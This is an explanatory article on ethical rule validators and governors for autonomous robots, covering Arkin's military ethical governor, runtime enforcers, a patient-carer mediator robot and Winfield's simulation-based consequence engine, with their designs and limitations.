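# Ethical rule validators for autonomous systems: how they are built and refined from simulation results

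## What a rule validator does between planner and actuators

An ethical rule validator is a software module that checks the planned actions of a robot, vehicle or other autonomous machine against explicit rules. It allows actions that comply and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes the same device as a "rule-based governor". The machine submits each plan to the governor and carries it out only if the governor approves. Other research communities have built much the same thing and called it a safety filter, a shield, a guardrail or a runtime enforcer.

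The idea goes back to the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin began designing for military robots in 2006. Later designs simulate each option before the robot acts (the Ethical Layer, from 2014) or constrain planners that learn by trial and error (shields, from 2017). Current interest comes partly from robots that use a large neural network to choose their actions. Nobody can inspect such a network and find the rule that keeps the robot out of an occupied bathroom. If the rule is written in a separate module, a nurse or a lawyer can read it and object to it, and an engineer can change it after a simulated run goes wrong.

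### From sensor to motor

A hospital delivery robot's sensors measure distances, light and wheel rotation. Perception software turns these measurements into a description, such as "a person standing 2.6 metres ahead", and prediction extends that description a few seconds into the future. The planner chooses what the robot does next, a low-level controller converts the choice into commands many times a second, and the actuators (motors, brakes, grippers) carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that one trained model may perform several of these functions. This matters because a validator needs a point between two stages where it can read a proposed action in the same terms its rules use.

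Planning usually has several layers. Autoware's *Planning component design*, part of the documentation for an open-source self-driving platform, describes one module that computes the route, others that decide on lane changes and stops, and others that turn those decisions into a trajectory. A trajectory is a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations, typically covering ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Validation comes after all these modules and immediately before control, but a designer could also place it at a higher or lower layer.

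| Place of the check | What it checks | What it has to go on | Time for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Take this box to bed 12" | The purpose and the recipient, nothing about the route | Often seconds |
| Task | "Enter the bay, stop by the bed" | The steps, and the people and objects they involve | About 100 to 500 milliseconds |
| Trajectory | Positions and speeds over the next seconds | Distances and timing; the purpose only if the planner passes it on | About 5 to 30 milliseconds in fast robots |
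| Motor command | Wheel speeds, joint positions | The state of the machine's own body and nearby obstacles | Down to 1 millisecond |

The time a validator has for each check depends on how often the layer it guards updates. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists reasoning layers that update 2 to 10 times a second and, beneath them, action layers that update 30 to 200 times a second. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a still lower layer, the whole-body controller in the robot maker Figure's Helix 02 system, which runs a thousand times a second. A validator slower than the layer it guards either delays the machine or judges an action that has already begun.

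In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for a care robot. An enforcer is a validator that can replace or add actions as well as block them. They measured an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a layer that makes ten decisions a second but about fifteen times too slow for one that makes 200 a second. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time was spent preparing data and passing messages between programs, so better engineering could probably reduce the delay.

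A validator that checks plans instead of motor commands has more context and more time to evaluate them, but less certainty about what the robot will physically do. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter on physical motion cannot detect that the handover is dangerous in context, while a module that reasons about context is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose using both a "decision gate" on plans and an "action gate" on motor commands.

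### Inputs and verdicts

Wherever it sits, a validator needs a proposed action, a description of the situation, a set of rules, and a fallback action for the machine to take when no proposed action passes.

A validator needs a current description of the vehicle and its surroundings. Autoware's *Planning Validator*, which checks trajectories, receives the vehicle's position and acceleration, the map, the route, the traffic lights and the raw obstacle points. By default it discards traffic-light information more than half a second old. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines a safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor that scores the proposed action, and a scheme that decides what the machine then executes.

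A validator can permit an action, veto it so that it never reaches the actuators, replace it, send it back to the planner for another attempt, or call a person. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) demonstrate replacement in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, using a simulated cruise control with a faulty controller. Without the enforcer, the controller brings the car within 10 metres of the car in front. The enforcer delays an early command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. Later it suppresses another such command at a gap of 79 metres, and soon afterwards it inserts a deceleration when the controller has issued no command. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a blunter kind of replacement, which hands control to a simpler backup controller whose behaviour engineers have verified.

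A validator's name does not show what it does with an invalid trajectory. By default, Autoware's validator reports an invalid trajectory and then publishes it unchanged. It intervenes only if the operator picks another setting, such as one that repeats the last valid trajectory and brings the vehicle to a soft stop.

The outcome also depends heavily on what the system does after a veto. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared fallbacks for a robot that must keep its payload away from an electrical hazard. With the same rule and margin, the robot succeeded at its task substantially more often when it backed away than when it held still. Making minimal corrections to the robot's own command did no better on the task and left considerably more hazard, because the corrections could keep the payload at the edge of the forbidden zone.

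### Kinds of rule

A veto can enforce a prohibition, provided the system is allowed to do nothing, but it cannot enforce an obligation to act, because refusing other actions does not make the required one happen. Sarwar and colleagues add that compliance with an obligation depends on what the system does later, so an enforcer has to look ahead and intervene while compliance is still possible. Few early systems could do this. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main implementations of the time and found that most only vetoed or ranked the options that the underlying system offered.

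Many rules also have exceptions, written as "unless" clauses, that cancel or replace the usual requirement. In one of De Sanctis and colleagues' care-robot rules, when a diabetic patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they cannot eat now, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. When several requirements within one rule apply, De Sanctis and colleagues give priority to the later exception. When separate rules conflict, the designer has to rank them or rewrite them until they no longer do.

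Safety rules guard against physical harm and usually use measurable terms, such as "keep a metre away", while ethical rules protect things that no sensor measures directly, such as consent or dignity. A standard example of an ethical rule is "Do not share a patient's data without consent." The categories overlap, though. Dennis and Fisher describe an aircraft system in which "do not collide with people" counts as an ethical concern, and choosing a metre as the safe distance already requires a judgement about how much risk and discomfort a faster delivery is worth.

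The line between ethical and legal rules can also be unclear. When De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about their data-sharing rule, one said its consent clause reflects a legal requirement, while two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The team agreed with the expert who considered it legal. The robot behaves the same either way, but the label matters to anyone who later wants to relax the clause, because a hospital can change its own policy but not the law.

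### One delivery, three rules

In this invented case, a robot is bringing medicine to bed 12, and its planner proposes one action: drive 4 metres forward at 0.6 metres a second and stop beside the bed. The validator holds three numbered rules, and if two conflict, the lower-numbered one takes priority.

1. Do not pass within 1 metre of a person at more than 0.3 metres a second.
2. Do not go behind a closed curtain, unless the delivery is urgent, in which case announce it and wait ten seconds first.
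3. When a delivery is due within five minutes, bring it to the bed or tell a nurse.

The laser scanner returns a cluster of points 2.6 metres ahead and 0.7 metres to the left of the path. The camera software labels the cluster a person and detects a closed curtain around the bed. The hospital's order system lists the delivery as routine and due in twenty minutes. The prediction software assumes the person will stay put, so the robot would pass within 0.7 metres of them. It would enter the one-metre circle after about 3.1 seconds, which leaves time for a check.

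The action fails rule 1 because 0.7 is less than 1 and 0.6 is more than 0.3. An enforcer could repair that by cutting the speed. The action also fails rule 2, because the curtain is closed and the delivery is routine, and no change of speed fixes that. Rule 3 will not apply for another fifteen minutes. The validator therefore vetoes the action, gives the reason and requests a new plan. The planner then proposes waiting at the entrance to the bay, which passes.

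If the delivery is urgent but the other inputs stay the same, the exception in rule 2 cancels the prohibition and replaces it with a duty, while rule 1 still applies. The validator's verdict changes to replacing the planned action with a new sequence, which is to announce the delivery, wait ten seconds, and pass the person at 0.3 metres a second.

The same set-up can fail in two ways. If the person is a visitor in a long dark coat and the camera software labels him a coat stand, rule 1 has nobody to apply to, and on an urgent delivery the robot passes him at full speed with the validator's approval. This is a violation let through, and no rewording of the rule would have prevented it. If a cleaner has left the curtain closed around an empty bed, perception is correct and rule 2 works as written, but the robot waits outside even though there is no patient whose privacy needs protecting. This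 is a needless veto, the blocking of an acceptable action, and the fault lies in the rule. Needless vetoes can harm people by delaying medicine, and staff who keep finding a stuck robot in the corridor will look for a way to switch the validator off.

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) tests a language model trained to classify written descriptions of conduct. The model flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable descriptions (about a fifth) and passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable ones (about a third), a difference that its overall accuracy of 73% doesn't show. The test used only text, and the model overfitted its training data, so the results are poor evidence about robots, but they illustrate the trade-off between needless vetoes and missed violations. The governor converts the model's output into a risk score and blocks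 anything at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but produces more needless vetoes.

### Two simulators

Simulation has two uses. While the robot is operating, an onboard simulator starts from the situation as the robot currently perceives it and predicts the outcome of a proposed action, which the validator then checks against its rules. Before release, engineers use a separate simulator in a laboratory to test the robot and its validator in scenarios (described situations with their people, objects and events).

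The on-board simulator has to finish before the robot moves. *WAtcher* (2026) measured how much predicting the outcome of an action improves a safety check for robot arms. The robot predicts the result of each candidate action in 29 milliseconds, and the check then classifies the action as safe or unsafe. Using only the current camera views, the check reached 80.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and on unsafe actions) on actions that the robot's own policy proposed. Adding the predicted result raised that to 85.3%. A slower model that took 640 milliseconds raised it to 87.2%, and even a perfect picture of the outcome, taken from a simulator, raised it to only 89.9%. Dennis and Fisher observe that simulating movement can show whether someone will get hurt, but is little use for establishing a risk to a person's free will, or to privacy among relatives and health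 workers.

Engineers can let the laboratory simulator run for hours, and it contains the true state of the scene. They placed the visitor in the corridor themselves, so they know when the robot's perception has missed him and can count both kinds of error. However, they learn only about the parts of the chain they include. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 randomly generated cases and got the expected response in every one. Their test program fed the conditions straight to the enforcer in place of the robot's perception, and the expected responses came from the rules themselves. The result shows that the software applies the rules as written, but not whether the robot can tell that a patient is distressed. Sarwar and colleagues point out that simulation models simplify, so even exhaustive success in simulated scenarios cannot guarantee reliability in the real world.

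### For and against a separate module

Outside developers can add or replace planners in Autoware, so it keeps validation separate from planning to preserve a minimum of safety whichever planner they install. Dennis and Fisher argue that separation lets engineers verify the ethical reasoning without also having to verify the accuracy of perception. Separation also lets people change the rules without changing the planner. In the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built, an administrator can upload a revised rule set while the robot is running.

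Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that robots built on large trained models cannot be safe without such modules. They argue that training can make good behaviour likely but puts no check between a bad decision and the motors, and that catastrophic failures seldom appear in training data. Their case rests on argument and illustrative scenarios, and it supports having some check at execution better than it supports their particular arrangement of gates.

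The main objection is that the validator usually depends on the perception of the system it checks, so if the perception software misses a visitor, neither the planner nor the validator can take that visitor into account. Simpler, separate sensing solves part of this problem. Autoware's emergency braking, for example, uses primitive obstacle data and should work even when the main perception system fails. But a sensor that detects obstacles cannot detect that a patient has withdrawn consent, so independence is harder to achieve for ethical rules than for safety rules. Using a second AI model as the judge does not clearly solve the problem either, since, as Kim and colleagues concede, models from different companies may share training data and fail together.

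The other objection is that a veto can come too late. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children vetoes the plan, and the robot stops mid-motion, still holding the pan. In their proposal, a monitoring layer that assesses risk for both gates turns the danger into a limit the action gate can enforce, requiring 1 metre of clearance around the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed for ordinary collision avoidance. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, and the robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan somewhere else.

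According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a filter's corrections can push a robot with a learned planner into situations unlike the demonstrations the planner was trained on, where its next proposals may be worse. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations before deployment, which fits the planner to the validator. A hospital that installs a stricter validator may then have to retrain the planner too, which is the work that keeping the validator separate was meant to avoid.

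## The ethical governor for military robots, from 2006

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, asked the US Army to fund what he called an artificial "conscience" for armed robots. His final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes a conscience that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell troops on a given mission when they may or must use force. According to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, he received $300,000 over three years, far less than for his earlier Defense Department work, and found the idea "a hard sell".

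Arkin spent the first year on an online survey of roboticists, military personnel, policymakers and the public. Of those who answered, 56% thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, and 66% wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion. Arkin spent the second year on the design and the third on a prototype. He described the design in a 117-page technical report. In the summary, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he calls these first steps "very preliminary". Dennis and Fisher note that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

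### Why a machine might do better than a soldier

Arkin starts from the assumptions, quoted in The World (2013), that warfare is inevitable and that autonomous systems will eventually take part in it. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives six reasons why such systems might come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

Arkin's most persuasive argument is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier who cannot identify what he sees has a reason to shoot first, but a commander can accept losing a robot, so its designers can make it hold fire until the identification is good. Robots also need not feel anger or fear, or suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner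 in 1988. He expects that robots will eventually have better sensors and combine information from more sources, faster. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations.

He bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Fewer than half thought that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect (47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines). Asked about reporting a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would. The survey shows that soldiers fall well short of the law, but it is weaker evidence that a governor would help. A module that checks decisions to fire would prevent none of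 the reported mistreatment, and a robot that never gets angry can still mistake a civilian for a fighter.

### What a constraint contains

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's control system and its actuators. The name comes from the mechanical governor that kept a steam engine within safe limits. A behavioural controller, the fast part of the planner, proposes actions, and the governor checks those that involve lethal force. A slower, deliberative part of the planner receives a notice if the governor intervenes.

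The governor's rules are called constraints, and each is a small database record. The published example protects cultural sites.

| Field | What it is for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Gives the legal source | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Brief description | Labels the rule for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
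| Full description | Gives the law or order in plain text | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Sets the order in which the governor applies rules | Left blank |
| Logical form | States the condition that the software tests | Target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark |

The software reasons only with the logical form. The descriptions let an operator who receives a veto read which law it is based on.

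The system stores its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory holds constraints that encode the laws of war. These constraints apply on every mission, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which commanders rewrite as needed.

### From evidence to verdict

Each time the controller proposes a lethal action, an evidence generator turns the sensor data, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is close to a medical facility", and posts them to a shared store called the evidence blackboard. A constraint interpreter fetches the active constraints from both memories and tests their logical forms against these statements. Depending on the result, the last component, the permitter, either passes the action to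 the actuators or suppresses it. The governor rebuilds the evidence on every cycle, so an earlier approval does not carry over.

An action has to pass four tests in order:

1. People have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it, and the perception software is more certain of what the target is than a threshold fixed beforehand.
2. Every active prohibition comes out false.
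3. At least one active obligation comes out true.
4. The governor has reduced the expected harm to civilians as far as it can, and what remains is within the limit for a target of that importance.

If any test fails, the robot holds its fire and resumes its mission. If a constraint caused the failure, the system reports that constraint to the planner and the human commander.

The third test treats an obligation, unusually, as a further condition for firing rather than as an action the governor must bring about. The mission's rules must call for an attack, not merely allow it. The robot therefore leaves alone any type of target that the rules of engagement omit. But if the encoded laws of war omit a type of protected site, the second test won't stop an attack there when an obligation matches.

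The fourth test comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths as well as avoid intending them. The governor searches for other ways to carry out the proposed action, discards any that break a prohibition, and estimates the civilian harm from the rest. It then looks up the acceptable harm in a table with five levels of military importance. The table allows no civilian harm at the lowest level and any amount at the highest. Its numbers were placeholders, and the third and fourth levels have identical limits. Because of the search, the governor can replace a proposed action with a less harmful one as well as block it.

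### Two missions in the simulator

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, its own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated aircraft patrolled an area, and the team set its controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first mission, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The prototype classifies a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table above applies and the permitter suppresses the attack. The team based this scenario loosely on an incident reported in 2006, in which US military officers, without a governor, made the same decision and declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

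In the second mission, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out every form of attack, and an obligation to engage convoys applies. The governor searches until it finds an option that spares both buildings, and approves it even though someone in the taxi may die. Its designers intended this result. In this system, "ethical" means compliant with the law of war, which accepts some civilian deaths.

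Both missions show that the software carries out its logic correctly. They do not test perception because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the scenarios identified the targets from the start. The demonstrations gave no rate of wrongful approvals or needless vetoes. They also did not compare the software with soldiers in the same situations, although the reason for the project is the claim that machines could do better than soldiers.

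### The responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), built a second component, the responsibility advisor, to determine who may overrule a machine that refuses to fire. It works mostly before the mission. It checks who the operator is and when they last trained, then shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept each one. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

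The design deliberately makes it easier for people to stop the robot from firing than to make it fire. One person can stop it at once, without explanation. Making it fire against a veto takes two people, who must acknowledge every rule they are breaking, and the system reports the override to higher authorities and military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that forces the robot to fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

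The override looks risky because it works as an "exclusive or", reversing the governor's current decision. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire in order to stop an attack. If the governor then changes its own decision to "do not fire" while the override is still in place, the override would turn that decision back into permission. Separate commands to permit and to forbid firing would avoid this.

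The advisor was also meant to answer objections from philosophers. Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong because somebody must be answerable for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for the machine's decisions. Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility becomes clear if people explicitly accept it at every stage, including those who write the constraints and those who translate them into code. Andreas Matthias had raised a related worry that no operator can predict what a machine that learns will do. Arkin and colleagues respond by forbidding learning during a mission and showing the operator every change to the rules before the next mission.

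This deals better with Matthias's argument than with Sparrow's. A signature establishes who agreed to answer for the robot, but it does not give that person any more control over whether the robot misidentifies a target. People who must click through a list before every mission may also stop reading it. The feasibility test does not show whether they would, because an experimenter played the new user and the team checked only whether the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The team left the effect on real users' decisions to later experiments.

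### The ethical adaptor

While the governor acts before the robot fires, the ethical adaptor, which Arkin developed with Patrick Ulam, acts after an approved action has turned out worse than expected. It keeps a single number that the designers call guilt, though they state that the robot feels nothing. The number can only rise during a mission. As it passes successive thresholds, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it disables them all. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

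Criticism from an operator raises the number, and so does the robot's own check, which compares the civilian harm it predicted with the harm that followed. In the published example the robot predicts no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results, and scales the sum by a factor for the importance of the mission, here 0.75:

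0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The first term is for the two deaths, the 50 is for civilian casualties one step above what the target's importance allowed, and the 25 is for the damage to the building. The sum is high enough to disable the most destructive weapons. After a second attack with unexpected civilian casualties, the total reaches the maximum of 100 and the robot can no longer fire.

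Arkin and colleagues say the weights were arbitrary, but the structure matters whatever their values. The two deaths contribute 2 points out of 77 before scaling, and nearly all the rest comes from harm beyond the permitted level. The robot's own check raises the number only when actual harm exceeds the prediction, so deaths that the robot correctly predicted and the governor allowed don't change it unless somebody complains. On a high-importance mission, the scaling factor falls to 0.5, so the same outcome adds only 38.5. The adaptor also needs someone to count the dead, and in the example soldiers happened to be nearby.

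The adaptor is an early, half-finished example of how results can change rules. The finished half automatically tightens the limits on the robot during the mission, without changing the wording of any constraint. In the unfinished half, a review after the mission of what had caused the guilt could add new prohibitions to the constraint set, and the responsibility advisor would show them to the next operator. Arkin's group designed this step but had not implemented it by 2012. The group also suggested, as future work, using simulations to set the adaptor's weights and thresholds.

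### Can the laws of war be coded?

The main objection to the governor is that its logic doesn't handle the hard parts of the law. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and the governor takes as given that the perception software has already done so. The designers call this a major assumption, and by 2012 they conceded that accurate discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The certainty threshold gives some protection when the software assigns low certainty to a classification, but none when it assigns high certainty to a wrong one, as when the hospital robot takes a visitor in a long coat for a coat stand. Some distinctions are also hard for any sensor, since a wounded fighter who has stopped fighting may look much like one who is taking cover.

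The second part of the objection concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with their military advantage. The two have no common unit, and critics hold that weighing them takes human judgement about the case at hand. The governor's table moves that judgement to whoever fills it in, days or weeks earlier, without knowing who will be in the taxi. Lawyers can examine a table in advance, which they can't do with a pilot's split-second decision, but filling in a table is a different act from the one the law describes. Even prohibitions that look simple lose detail when they are written as constraints. The 1954 Hague Convention allows forces to waive the protection of cultural property when military necessity imperatively requires it, but the constraint in the example has no such exception.

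Arkin answers his critics in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He says that the right standard is the conduct of human soldiers, not perfection. A robot could meet that standard without a person's full moral faculties, he argues, if it worked only in narrow, well-defined situations, an idea known as "bounded morality". He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, though he expects success "not soon and not easily", and he calls his own system "baby-steps" tested in simulation. He points out that existing law forbids the use of such weapons until they can show adequate distinction and proportionality. He therefore supports a moratorium, but considers the outright ban that Human Rights Watch and others wanted premature, since research might show that robots protect civilians better.

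His proposed standard is fair, and it makes the dispute measurable, because people could compare how often soldiers and robots misjudge the same situations. His project measured neither rate. Perception software has improved greatly since 2013, which weakens the first part of the objection but does little to answer the second, because even perfect perception does not settle how many civilian deaths a target would justify.

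Some critics would object even to a governor that worked, and better rules or sensors would not answer their objection. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but defends the intuition that something is still wrong with such targeting.

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the Defense Department gave him little or no feedback on the finished system, though the department's research agency, DARPA, later started a programme called ASIMOV on measuring the ethics of autonomous weapons. The design was next applied in medicine.

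### A mediator for patients and carers

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2017), Shim and Arkin adapted the military design for a robot that sits in on sessions between Parkinson's patients and their carers and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's facial muscles until their expression goes blank. Carers then misread what the patient feels, and the relationship suffers.

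The evidence generator and the blackboard are almost unchanged, but the governor now monitors two people instead of a planner and normally does nothing. A yes-or-no permission would not work here because the robot has to choose what to say or do. Shim and Arkin therefore turned the constraints into if-then rules and added a field to the record for the response that a broken rule triggers.

The six rules come from clinical manuals. Four are prohibitions, against yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too quiet, and two are obligations, to stay until the end of the session and to keep everyone safe. Each rule is tied to something a sensor can detect. For yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes, and the rule fires when the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time. For interrupting, the robot looks for speech that overlaps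 the carer's, ignoring noises of agreement such as "uh-huh". When several rules fire, it follows a fixed order of priority and picks at random between rules of equal priority. It might turn its head to the patient and say "Let's calm down now". It also keeps a short history so that it does not repeat a response that has just failed.

The rules suit their purpose less well than the software does. The robot is needed because carers misjudge patients, yet five of the six rules regulate the patient's behaviour, and only the safety rule mentions the carer. The source material is probably part of the reason. The main manual behind the anger rules is a guide to outpatient treatment for substance abuse, and another source gives advice on "handling the angry patient". Parkinson's disease also commonly weakens the voice, so a symptom could trigger a rule that treats quietness as withdrawal. A patient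 who wants to leave a session early may have a good reason, which a pressure sensor in the seat cannot detect.

A specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's caught some of this on review and told the team to put safety above every other rule and make more use of each patient's diagnosis and history. The specialist also told them to reword responses that seemed to blame the patient, even though the wording came from the medical literature. Shim and Arkin changed the rules accordingly.

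The next round of changes drew on staged interactions. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes how the team put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed acted situations in which it should step in. People aged 60 or over watched the videos in interviews and said whether the robot's responses were appropriate, and the team used their answers to look for improvements to the rules. People outside the project could therefore say a rule was wrong even when the governor had applied it correctly, unlike in the MissionLab demonstrations, where the designers' own rules defined the correct result.

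## Robots that simulate each option before acting, from 2014

Arkin's governor tested most of its rules against facts about the present, such as whether a target stood near a hospital. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory began applying rules to predictions instead. Their robot uses a simulator that models the robot, the people nearby and the surroundings. Before it moves, the robot simulates each available action and applies the rules to the predicted outcomes.

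The simulator also simulates what will happen if the robot does nothing, so the robot can step in when staying put is predicted to be the worst option. A veto could not make it do this, because a veto only blocks actions.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part of the robot that simulates its options a "consequence engine". They illustrate it with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The engine simulates four actions and scores the danger of each outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

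| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot must pick an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it must pick the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her, which a flat ban on touching people would have blocked. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to the first law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

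On Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield described the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's controller and only rules out actions. In the hole example, however, the engine rules out every action but one, which amounts to choosing that action.

### Rescues at the edge of a hole

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and another stood in for a person and drove straight at a virtual hole 60 centimetres square, which it could not detect. The second robot steered around obstacles, so the first could rescue it by getting in its way.

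The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half second between updates it could simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a drive to one point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

The experiment avoided most of the difficulties a robot would face outside a laboratory. Overhead cameras supplied the robots' positions, a laptop ran the simulator, and the programmers had entered the location of the hole. The predictions also relied on the assumption that the other e-puck would keep going in a straight line at its current speed.

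On its own, the robot reached its goal without entering the hole in every run. When the team added an e-puck in danger, the robot left its route, intercepted it and then continued to its goal, again in every run. The team then added a second e-puck in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, over 33 such runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14.

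In those 14 runs, the robot had time to save one e-puck. The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other, and arriving too late for both. The engine ran a new simulation every half second from the latest positions and kept no record of its earlier choice. This usually helped, because each new run corrected errors in the previous prediction. But when the two dangers were nearly equal, a small change in position could reverse their ranking, and the robot had no rule that made it complete a rescue it had started. When it did save one e-puck, this was usually because a small difference in starting time or position had made one danger appear first.

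Winfield's team considered adding a tie-break but decided against it, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. That is a good reason not to let engineers rank people by age or importance, but a weaker one for not having the robot pick one person at random and stick with the choice, which favours nobody. A reader of the blog post quoted an Asimov novel in which robots do this. Leaving out the tie-break was itself a design choice, and as a result both e-pucks reached the hole in 14 runs.

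### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, turned the consequence engine into a general design, the Ethical Layer, that engineers could add to many kinds of robot. It has four modules:

1. The generation module adds options that the robot's planner has not proposed. In a factory, for example, it could always add "stop the person who is approaching the dangerous machine".
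2. The prediction module works out where each option would lead, for the robot and for the people around it.
3. The evaluation module contains the ethical rules. It gives each predicted outcome a score, or a pass or fail, and can then block an option or force the robot to take one.
4. The interpretation module explains the choice to people, for instance by telling someone that the robot stopped her because the room ahead is dangerous.

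The layer is an enforcer because it can force an action as well as block one. If no option passes, the evaluation module reports the problem to the generation module, which looks for options that avoid it. For example, if the planner proposes opening the door to room 221 and the prediction module finds that this would hit somebody, the generation module can suggest warning the person first. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this loop to matter most for robots with many possible movements, because they cannot try them all. In their experiments, they used a fixed procedure to generate options and did not build the interpretation module.

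To check a goal, such as delivering a package, the layer's simulator works out the movements involved and then predicts their results.

### Detail against time

A prediction module could look up an action's usual result in a table, or use a network trained on past results, instead of simulating the action. These methods take less computing, but a simulator can handle combinations that nobody has stored.

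A crude simulator treats everybody as moving in a straight line at constant speed, while a detailed one models physics and sensors. More detail makes each prediction slower, so the robot can check fewer options before it has to act. The 2014 robot could spend about 17 milliseconds on each option, in a flat world where it already knew the position of everything. Spending longer on each prediction may also help little. In WAtcher, the safety check for robot arms, a much slower predictor improved the verdicts only slightly.

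In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) consider the model of the human potentially the most challenging part of the layer. They expect a robot with a narrow job to need only a narrow model, and they cite a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer. In their own model, a person walks in a straight line to the place they are looking at and stops half a metre from any robot in the way.

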